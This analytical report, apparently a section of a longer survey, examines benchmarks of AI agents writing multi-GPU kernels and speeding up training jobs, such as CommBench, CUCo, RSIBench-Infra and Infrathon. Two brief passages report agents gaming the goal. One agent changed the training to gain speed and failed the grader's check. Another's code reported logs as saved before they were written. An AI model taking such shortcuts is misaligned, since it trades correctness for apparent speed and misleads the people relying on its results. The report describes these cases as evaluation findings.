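### Kernels for problems nobody had tuned

Chan and colleagues highlight three generated kernels for operations that had no optimized public version. They checked each on four H100s with 100 random inputs.

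The first comes from NeMo-RL, NVIDIA's software for training language models by reinforcement learning. This code calculates how likely the model was to choose each token after unlikely options have been discarded. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each of the four GPUs holds the scores for 8,000. The original code gathers the scores for the whole vocabulary before discarding any options. Gemini 3 Pro's kernel replaces the NCCL collectives with exchanges through symmetric memory and fuses several of the remaining steps. It was up to 2.06 times as fast as the original.

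GPT-5.5 wrote the other two. One is for Hyena, an alternative to attention for long sequences. The original code repeatedly rearranges the data with all-to-all operations, while the new kernel reads the pieces it needs from the other GPUs and computes on them in the same pass. Its best speedup was 1.72x, but it did worse on longer sequences, which are the main reason to split this work among GPUs.

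The last kernel is for SAM 3, a model that tracks objects in video. The GPUs compare the outlines of the objects they detect and remove duplicates. Each outline is a grid of 65,536 pixels, each marked as inside or outside the object. GPT-5.5 stored each pixel as a single bit, so an outline takes 8 KB, and measured the overlap with an instruction that counts bits. The speedup was up to 1.40x.

Together AI describes these kernels as faster than anything publicly available. That is easy to achieve when the only public version is plain PyTorch and NCCL code. The reported speedups are also the best over several input sizes. The kernels are still useful because, as with Meta's kernels for rare operations, few companies would pay an expert to write them. Arora says that adapting some hand-tuned multi-GPU code to a different number format can take five or six months.

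### Filling in an expert's program

CommBench uses a harder baseline. Its 101 tasks come from programs that communication experts wrote or took from production software, and Ma and colleagues compare each solution with the expert's version. The model receives a source file with the core of the program missing and has to fill it in. The grader confirms that the rest of the file hasn't changed, compiles the program with a hidden script and tests it on random inputs. The expert solutions stay private so that future models can't train on them.

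Collective operations make up 32 of CommBench's tasks, and 19 fuse communication with computation. Another 16 send data between a pair of GPUs, and nine handle the uneven traffic of mixture-of-experts models. The other 25 cover supporting work, such as setting up a connection or registering memory for a transfer. Unlike ParallelKernelBench, CommBench also tests RDMA between nodes.

Ma and colleagues count a program as matching the expert's speed if it runs at least 95% as fast. In the table, average speed is relative to the expert's and covers only the programs that passed. The last two rows come from a later test, in which the two cheaper models could revise their code until their total cost was about the same as that of GPT-5.5's single round.

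| Model | Rounds | Passed | Matched expert speed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | one | 57.4% | 30.7% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | one | 36.6% | 25.7% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 33.7% | 20.8% | 0.84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | one | 30.7% | 18.8% | 0.90 |
| GLM-5.1 | one | 29.7% | 17.8% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | one | 26.7% | 15.8% | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | one | 19.8% | 12.9% | 1.00 |
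| Gemini 3.1 Pro | several | 66.3% | 45.5% | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 61.4% | 37.6% | 1.13 |

In a single round, the weaker models had higher average speeds than GPT-5.5. They passed mostly easier tasks, where it's easier to match the expert's speed. GPT-5.5 also passed harder ones, and eight of its programs were more than 40% slower than the expert's.

The 30.7% for GPT-5.5 probably understates how often its working code was fast. It passed 58 tasks, but only 51 of those had a meaningful speed to measure. A program that sets up a connection, for instance, may either work or not. GPT-5.5 matched the expert on 31 tasks, or 61% of the 51.

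### Do more rounds help?

In the June blog post that introduced CommBench, Ma and colleagues concluded that compiler feedback and repeated attempts "alone cannot close" the gaps in the models' abilities. They based this on a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the seven models, with five rounds per task.

In the August paper, DeepSeek had solved 20 tasks after the first round and 42 after the fifth. The second round added eight, the third four, the fourth two and the fifth eight, so there was no sign that the gains had run out. DeepSeek improved mainly on tasks that use common libraries. It still solved none of the 12 tasks for MSCCL++, a specialised communication library from Microsoft, and only one of the 24 for ThunderKittens.

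The paper also compares the models at equal cost. A single round cost $0.21 per task with Claude Opus 4.7, $0.26 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $1.91 with GPT-5.5. If later rounds cost as much as the first, the price of one GPT-5.5 round would pay for about nine rounds with Claude or seven with Gemini. With the extra rounds, both models nearly doubled their pass rates and overtook GPT-5.5. Once a program worked, the models used the remaining rounds to make it faster, and the average speed of the passing programs rose above that of the experts' programs.

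So the pessimistic June conclusion was too broad. Retries helped stronger models a lot, although about a third of the tasks remained unsolved. The conclusion may still hold for unfamiliar libraries, because Ma and colleagues don't break down the equal-cost results by library.

The team gave GPT-5.5 only one round, citing its budget. At $1.91 per task, a second round on all 101 tasks would have cost about $193. Like the first KernelBench scores, GPT-5.5's CommBench result is a poor guide to what a model could do as an agent.

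### Unknown functions, wrong order and deadlock

Many CommBench programs failed because the model didn't know the library. In one easy task, each model had to write two ThunderKittens kernels of fewer than ten lines each for an all-to-all. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched the expert's speed to within 0.25%. Code from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 didn't compile because it left out a prefix before a type name. DeepSeek called functions that don't exist and didn't get its program to work in five rounds.

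A harder task required a complete all-to-all in MSCCL++ but didn't describe the method. None of the seven models wrote code that compiled. Most of them invented parts of the library, and DeepSeek included a different nonexistent header file in each of its last four rounds. Compiler errors can show that a file doesn't exist, but not which file to use instead.

An engineer would look this up in the documentation and header files. Ma and colleagues suggest giving these to models, but their main results were obtained without them and so partly measure how much of each library a model remembers. The June post overstates the problem when it puts every model near zero on specialised libraries. GPT-5.5 solved 13 of the 24 ThunderKittens tasks and two of the five for NCCL's device interface, which lets GPU threads start transfers. On MSCCL++, it solved only two of 12.

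Mistakes in the order of events are harder to fix by looking something up. In another CommBench task, some threads on a single GPU produce data and others wait for a signal that the data is ready. All the models failed. In three of their programs, the GPU ran the waiting threads before the producers had delivered anything, but the same mistake had different effects. GPT-5.5's program waited forever, a deadlock. Gemini's stopped waiting after a fixed number of checks and read memory that had not been filled. Claude's also misread the signal and returned wrong results.

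In ParallelKernelBench, strong models' code failed to compile less often, probably because they can write ordinary CUDA without a specialised library. Weaker models' code still mostly failed to compile. The stronger models more often wrote code that ran but returned wrong results or deadlocked, for instance because the code was inconsistent across GPUs about which one held which part of the data. In the agent loop, Gemini's gains came from fixing syntax errors, wrong array shapes and simple crashes. Feedback had a similar effect on R1 in KernelBench.

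Even correct programs often moved data inefficiently. Together AI found that most used the copy engine or ordinary load and store instructions, and very few used TMA or had the switch do the adding. The company blames scarce training data and the complexity of these features. That may not be the whole explanation, because Arora reports that models struggled with such choices even when the prompt explained the trade-offs.

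*FastKernels* points out that both benchmarks test each program by itself. Its own communication tasks are part of models split by tensor parallelism, so a kernel also has to work inside the model that calls it.

### Agents that redesign a whole program

CUCo addresses several of these failures. It converts a program in which the CPU launches NCCL operations between compute kernels into one in which GPU threads start the transfers. This requires NCCL's device interface, which is new and which models have barely learned. Varadharajan and colleagues therefore prompt Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the interface's documentation, its header files and a working example, along with a description of the GPUs and their links.

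Before an agent writes any code, it has to commit to eight design choices. These include whether to write directly to another GPU's memory or use RDMA, how large each transfer should be, when it should happen, and how a GPU detects that data has arrived. At a barrier, all the GPUs wait for one another, which is safe but slow. With a signal, the receiver waits for only one sender, which allows more overlap, but a misplaced signal can cause a data race.

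The work then has two stages. The first agent only has to produce a correct program, so it makes the most cautious choice each time. It sets up the shared memory, then replaces the NCCL operations, while another model diagnoses any errors. The second agent runs an evolutionary search starting from that program. Each new version has to compile and produce correct results before the system times it. The agent mostly rewrites the program early in the search and makes small changes later.

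On a mixture-of-experts layer split between two nodes, the original program took 144 ms. The first correct version was slower, at about 206 ms by the team's scoring formula, but the search reached 118 ms within three generations. Asking the model to improve the program 20 times, without a population of earlier versions, reached only 142 ms. When the team skipped the first stage, the first five generations all failed to compile or deadlocked. The search still reached about 121 ms, so the first stage mainly saved effort.

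Across four workloads, CUCo cut running time by 5.3 to 36.2%, a speedup of up to 1.57x. Each search took 0.8 to 1.8 hours and cost $5 to $11 in model fees. The workloads all ran on two to four GPUs.

Varadharajan and colleagues also compared CUCo with DeepEP, an expert-written library for mixture-of-experts communication, on two GPUs in one node. Half of each GPU's tokens stay on that GPU. CUCo's program processes those first, which takes 3.04 ms, while the other half arrives in about 1 ms. DeepEP moves the tokens in 0.47 ms, but the GPU waits for them. The whole layer took 7.38 ms with CUCo and 8.42 ms with DeepEP.

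The CUCo paper attributes this 12% gain to overlapping the transfer with computation, but by its own measurements, overlap accounts for only 0.47 ms of the 1.04 ms saved. Another 0.58 ms came from faster conversion of the numbers to 8 bits before the transfer, which is unrelated to overlap. The paper also compares CUCo only with the standard step-by-step use of DeepEP, although DeepEP has the tools to build the same overlap. The result shows that an agent can find a sensible schedule, but it doesn't test the agent against an expert who is trying to find one.

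CUCo also cut the time for attention on four GPUs from 1,231 to 1,092 ms. One thread block handles all the communication, and 80 others start on each tile as soon as it arrives. Both times are suspiciously long. Even if each GPU holds 4,096 tokens, the attention needs about 690 billion operations per GPU, which should take about 35 ms on an A100's general-purpose units at 19.5 trillion operations per second. Unless the measurement covers more work than the paper describes, the attention kernel is around 30 times slower than the hardware allows. Fixing that would save far more time than overlapping the communication did.

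### Results from newer models

The published results for both benchmarks stop at models from the first half of 2026, and later models are much better at single-GPU kernels. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that Claude Fable reached an 18.71x speedup over optimized PyTorch code on KernelBench-Mega, while GPT-5.5 reached 4.34x. The benchmark rewards fusing many operations into one large kernel. It uses only one GPU, so it doesn't measure communication code, though the result makes progress there likely.

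In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra's kernels ran faster on average than the experts' on D2K-BENCH. The benchmark includes some multi-GPU tasks, but the average covers all 26 tasks, so a model could score well without being equally good at writing communication code.

Vals AI's *NVIDIA/nccl* (2026) tests newer models on NCCL itself, with 30 programming tasks from the library's public code. In August, Claude Opus 5 solved 14 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 13 and Muse Spark 1.2 solved 11, all with the same simple agent. In the task that Vals AI shows in detail, the model has to write a Python interface for NCCL's expert-parallel functions that loads without a GPU. Solving such a task is evidence that a model can help maintain a communication library, but the task doesn't test whether the model can make a transfer fast or keep eight GPUs from deadlocking.

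## Which skills of training systems engineering do kernel tasks test?

Kernels and communication code are only part of training systems engineering. For most of 2025 and 2026, kernel scores were almost the only evidence of how well agents might do the rest of the work. In November 2026, two benchmarks appeared in which agents speed up whole training jobs, so less of that ability now has to be guessed from kernel scores.

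### METR's list of omissions

When METR published its KernelBench results in February 2025, it listed the main differences between the tasks and real kernel engineering. The tasks use only one GPU, leave out training, have fixed input sizes, and start from plain PyTorch instead of tuned CUDA code. Nobody had tested people on the same tasks, so it was hard to judge how good a given speedup was. METR added that companies also judge a kernel by how well the whole model performs.

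Later benchmarks filled most of these gaps, though each usually filled only one or two. ParallelKernelBench and CommBench added communication, and SOL-ExecBench added backward passes and varied input sizes. AgentKernelArena gave agents Triton kernels that engineers had already tuned. D2K-BENCH and RE-Bench compared agents with human experts, though only one of RE-Bench's tasks is to write a kernel.

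### Benchmarks with whole training jobs

The effect of an agent's changes on a complete job went unmeasured the longest. *RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight hours to speed up each of 20 working AI systems, 16 that run models and four that train them. The agents started from official recipes for widely used software and could change anything from the scheduling to individual kernels. The training tasks use NVIDIA's H20, a slower version of the H100 for the Chinese market.

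| Training task | GPUs | Time per step at the start | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on maths problems, 30 billion parameters | 8 | 10 minutes | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuning on maths problems, 7 billion | 8 | 2.4 seconds | 1.5 |
| Training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger one | 16, in two nodes | 67 seconds | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on geometry problems with images, 8 billion | 8 | 13 minutes | 1.6 |

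The last column follows from the researchers' estimate of the speed-of-light bound for each job. The reinforcement learning steps are long because the model must write thousands of answers before learning from them.

The grader also checks that the agent has not changed the training. It replays fixed data and compares the loss (the quantity that training reduces) and the size of the gradient with those of the original code. In three of the four tasks, the loss must stay within 2% of the original and the gradient size within 15% at every update. Qwen3.8-Max made the fine-tuning task 1.25 times as fast but failed this check, so it scored zero.

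Agents sped up the job by a factor of more than 1.1 in 66% of the 130 results. GPT-6 Astra did so on 16 of the 20 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.33. The results mainly concern inference, and each agent ran only once per task.

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more time, 12 hours for a task that covers a single operation and 24 for anything larger. Of its 25 tasks, eleven cover a single operation, five cover a component such as a memory cache, and nine cover a complete workflow. Ten of the 25 are about training. In one workflow, which trains an image generator, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash raised its score by 14% by loading data while the GPUs were training. A kernel task can't test for that improvement, because the grader has already put the data on the GPU.

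### Skills and the tasks that test them

The table gives an example task for each skill. A rank is one of the processes in a distributed program, which usually runs one process per GPU.

| Skill | Test on one GPU | Test on several GPUs | No public test found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a bottleneck | Diagnose a slow kernel with a profiler (CudaForge) | Speed up a whole training step (RSIBench-Infra) | Diagnose a slowdown in a live run on hundreds of GPUs |
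| Reasoning about memory traffic | Fuse several operations (KernelBench Level 2) | Read another GPU's memory directly (ParallelKernelBench) | – |
| Low-level coding | Write a kernel as fast as an expert's (D2K-BENCH) | Program transfers between nodes (CommBench) | – |
| Numerical precision | Calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers (SOL-ExecBench) | Keep the loss and gradients close to the original (RSIBench-Infra) | Catch errors that take thousands of updates to appear |
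| Backward passes | Write a kernel for a gradient calculation (SOL-ExecBench) | Speed up fine-tuning (RSIBench-Infra) | – |
| Coordinating ranks | – | Write an all-to-all that doesn't hang (CommBench) | Coordinate hundreds of ranks in overlapping groups |
| Profiling across machines | – | Speed up a job on two nodes (RSIBench-Infra) | Find one slow machine among hundreds |
| Fitting a model in memory | Measure a kernel's peak memory use (KernelBench-Verified) | Change the memory layout of a training job (RSIBench-Infra) | Decide how to divide a new model among hundreds of GPUs |
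| Keeping a long run stable | – | – | Recover from a crash or a sudden rise in the loss |

Of these skills, kernel tasks best test reasoning about memory traffic. An engineer who fuses two operations to avoid a trip to main memory uses much the same reasoning to avoid a transfer over NVLink, but with a different bandwidth. Low-level coding skill carries over less completely, because practice with ordinary CUDA doesn't teach a model the function names in a specialised library such as MSCCL++.

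Kernel tasks are a weak test of finding bottlenecks because they tell the agent which code to speed up. In Infrathon, agents sometimes failed at a more basic step, timing the right code. Qwen 3.8 Flash compared 20 versions of a kernel, but every trial ran the same stored copy. It noticed the problem, cleared the copy and repeated the comparison. GLM 5.3 Flash edited one function and timed another with the same name. Both agents were working on single operations, and a training job has many more places to make these mistakes.

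Numerical precision involves more than staying within a tolerance. One Infrathon task requires kernels to compute attention in 4-bit numbers and to round the attention weights before adding them up. The kernels written by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 added up the weights before rounding them. Their errors in the public tests were less than 40% of what the tolerance allowed, and a language-model reviewer rejected them only because it compared the code with the instructions. RSIBench-Infra's checks on the loss and gradients are closer to what a training engineer needs, but they cover between 8 and 64 updates. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't show whether a full run would produce an equally good model.

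Managing memory is another skill that kernel tasks test only in part. *KernelBench-Verified* records how much memory a kernel needs but doesn't set a limit. In training, the GPUs also have to hold gradients, the optimizer's data and the results that each layer saves for the backward pass. Engineers can save memory by discarding some of those results and recalculating them later, but this takes extra time. RSIBench-Infra lets agents rearrange memory and process each batch in smaller pieces. But the model, the GPUs and the total batch size are fixed, so the agents start from a job that already fits in memory.

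Profiling across machines is different from profiling one GPU because one late GPU delays all the others, which have to wait for it at the next collective operation. If each GPU is late on one step in 1,000, fewer than 1% of steps have a late GPU in a job with eight GPUs, but 63% do in a job with 1,000. The engineer has to find out which GPU was late, and it may be a different one each time. A job on two nodes tests some of this skill, but an agent can still look at all 16 GPUs one by one.

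No public benchmark appears to test whether an agent can keep a long run stable. RSIBench-Infra leaves out checkpointing, the regular saving of a run's state so that it can resume after a crash. Testing only speed could be harmful here, as an example from Infrathon shows. DeepSeek's code for training a video generator reported its logs as saved before the disk had finished writing them. This saves time, and nobody would notice the problem until a crash destroyed the unwritten data. The reviewer caught it because the task's instructions required the write to finish first.

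### Feedback in seconds or in hours

An agent can compile, test and time a kernel within seconds. In RSIBench-Infra's reinforcement learning task on maths problems, a step initially takes ten minutes. An agent that did nothing but run the job for eight hours would see only 47 steps. It can test parts of the job separately, as engineers do, but then it has to judge which results will still hold in the full job.

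Some faults don't appear in a short test. Suppose a GPU breaks down once every five years on average. An agent working on one GPU for a day will almost certainly not see a breakdown, while a run on 16,000 GPUs would have one about every 2.7 hours. Timing-dependent deadlocks and rounding errors that build up slowly are also easy to miss in a small test.

Each trial also costs far more than an attempt at a kernel, so an agent has to choose its trials carefully. Current agents are not very good at this. *ComputeWise* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine optimizers for training a language model. Half an hour of training was enough to show that eight of them could not meet the target, so any further training with them was wasted. The model's tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520. Across eight models, only 52% of the GPU time went to work needed to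 reach the answer. In tests with five of these models, better software around them removed more than 80% of the extra time, so the waste may be fairly easy to reduce.

Infrathon has the most direct evidence that larger tasks are better handled in one long run than in several short ones. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six tasks, comparing one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long, so that total GPU time was equal. The best short run reached 102.6% of the long run's score on single operations, 96.9% on components, and 77.3% on complete workflows. Only two of the six tasks were workflows, but both models scored higher with the long run on each. In RE-Bench, by contrast, repeated short attempts worked very well for agents.

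### Do the same models do well on both?

If kernel skill carries over to other work, models that write better kernels should also do better at that work. The table gives results for the four models that have scores on both KernelBench-Verified (all levels) and CommBench (a single round).

| Model | Average speedup of kernels | Correct kernels | Communication tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 57.4% |
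| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 30.7% |

The four models rank in the same order by average speedup as by communication tasks passed. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, so an exact match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But the match depends on the measure. Gemini ranks last instead of second by share of correct kernels, and Kimi ranks just ahead of Claude by share of kernels that beat PyTorch (40.9% against 40.5%).

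The differences on CommBench are also small. Gemini, Claude and Kimi passed 37, 34 and 31 of the 101 tasks, so rerunning the benchmark could easily change their order. In the equal-cost test by Ma and colleagues, Gemini and Claude both overtook GPT-5.5. Even a reliable match between rankings would not show that kernel skill itself carries over, because a model that is better at programming in general would do better on both kinds of task.

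GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have results on both D2K-BENCH and RSIBench-Infra, where the models worked as agents. They again rank in the same order on both, but the gaps between them are very different. Astra scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.3 on kernels, while its median speedup on whole systems was only a little higher, at 1.33 against 1.28. This may be partly because official recipes leave less room for improvement than a first attempt at a kernel does.

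Infrathon is the best of these comparisons because the same six models worked on tasks of every size under similar rules. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on nine of the 11 single operations and six of the nine workflows, so the same model was best at both small and large tasks. But it won only two of the five component tasks, and the three inference tasks among those five had three different winners.

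### Shortening a whole training run

Some research tasks are closer to training systems engineering than kernel tasks are, because the agent has to shorten a complete training run, as in RE-Bench's fine-tuning task. The best-known public example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a 124-million-parameter language model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on one node with eight H100s. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three.

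Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned this history into 19 tasks. In each, the agent receives the code of one record and has to match the speed of the next. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent gets it down to 9, the agent has recovered half of their improvement. The researchers left out one record because its entire speedup came from installing a newer version of PyTorch.

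Without hints, none of the four models recovered more than 20% on average. o3-mini recovered about 40% when given a pseudocode description of the human change, and 46% when also given two longer explanations. But on one record, which used a PyTorch tool that was probably newer than the models' training data, adding the tool's documentation lowered o3-mini's score from 10% to 6%.

The agents were also bad at building on their own work. When o3-mini had to continue from its own code instead of the human record, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. All of these models are from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The test's compute requirement is still relevant, since an average run took about ten hours on eight H100s.

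By early 2026, AI systems were setting records themselves. *Aster* (2026) reports that an agent cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mainly by refining Triton kernels and avoiding repeated calculations. Two earlier AI systems had improved the record by 0.9% and 1.3%. So kernel skill shortened a whole training run on several GPUs, but only by 1.6 seconds. People had already tuned that code for a year and a half, which left little to gain.

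The NanoGPT speedrun mixes engineering with research. Some records came from faster code and others from better training methods, such as the Muon optimizer. A separate competition for optimizers counts training steps instead of seconds, so it hardly tests engineering. A change that saved one step would count as progress even if it doubled the time each step took. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best result in this competition was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for people.

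Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on the same kind of task. Claude Fable 5 needed the fewest steps, 2,726. Kimi K3 needed 2,930, fewer than Claude Opus 4.8 (3,018) or GPT-5.6 Sol (3,042), although it scored lower than both on D2K-BENCH. An agent that is better at improving how a model learns is therefore not always better at writing kernels. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from such a speedrun would work at larger scale. Its runs lasted up to eight days on eight H200s, while OpenAI's NanoGPT test of GPT-5.6 Sol used one H100 for less than a day.

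The training tasks in RSIBench-Infra and Infrathon are closer to the real work than kernel tasks or the speedrun. They use the software that engineers use, and RSIBench-Infra's fixed rules for learning stop an agent from gaining speed by changing the training method.

### The case for and against transfer

The best argument that kernel skill carries over is that agents have already used it to speed up larger systems. In RSIBench-Infra, GPT-6 Astra wrote a new attention kernel for GLM-5.3, a model with 744 billion parameters running on 16 GPUs, and the whole system became 1.80 times as fast. All 15 submissions with specialised matrix multiplication code made their system more than 1.1 times as fast, as did 15 of the 20 that fused operations. Kernel and systems work also follow a similar method, in which the agent measures, changes one thing and measures again. If the best model for single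 operations is usually the best for workflows, as in Infrathon, kernel scores are a reasonable first guide to which model to try.

However, most of the gains on whole systems came with other kinds of changes. RSIBench-Infra counted 31 successful submissions that changed how the system stores and reuses data, and 31 that changed how it compiles or launches its work. In 22 submissions, the agent made the system predict several words ahead and then check them, which speeds up writing answers but not the weight updates in training. A submission can appear in several of these groups, so the counts don't show which change produced the speedup. FastKernels also found that generated kernels often fail inside a larger program. And agents can't rely on making hundreds of attempts when each one takes hours.

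How well kernel tasks test training systems engineering depends on why large training runs lose time. If most of the lost time comes from slow code in a job that otherwise works, kernel tasks test a central part of the skill, and the new benchmarks test much of the rest. If it comes from crashes, slow machines and training that goes wrong after a week, a high kernel score is weak evidence, because nothing in a kernel task resembles the work of handling these problems. Evaluators could begin to test that work without thousands of GPUs. They could slow down one GPU in a group of 16, or stop a process halfway through a run, and see whether an agent finds the cause and gets the job going again.
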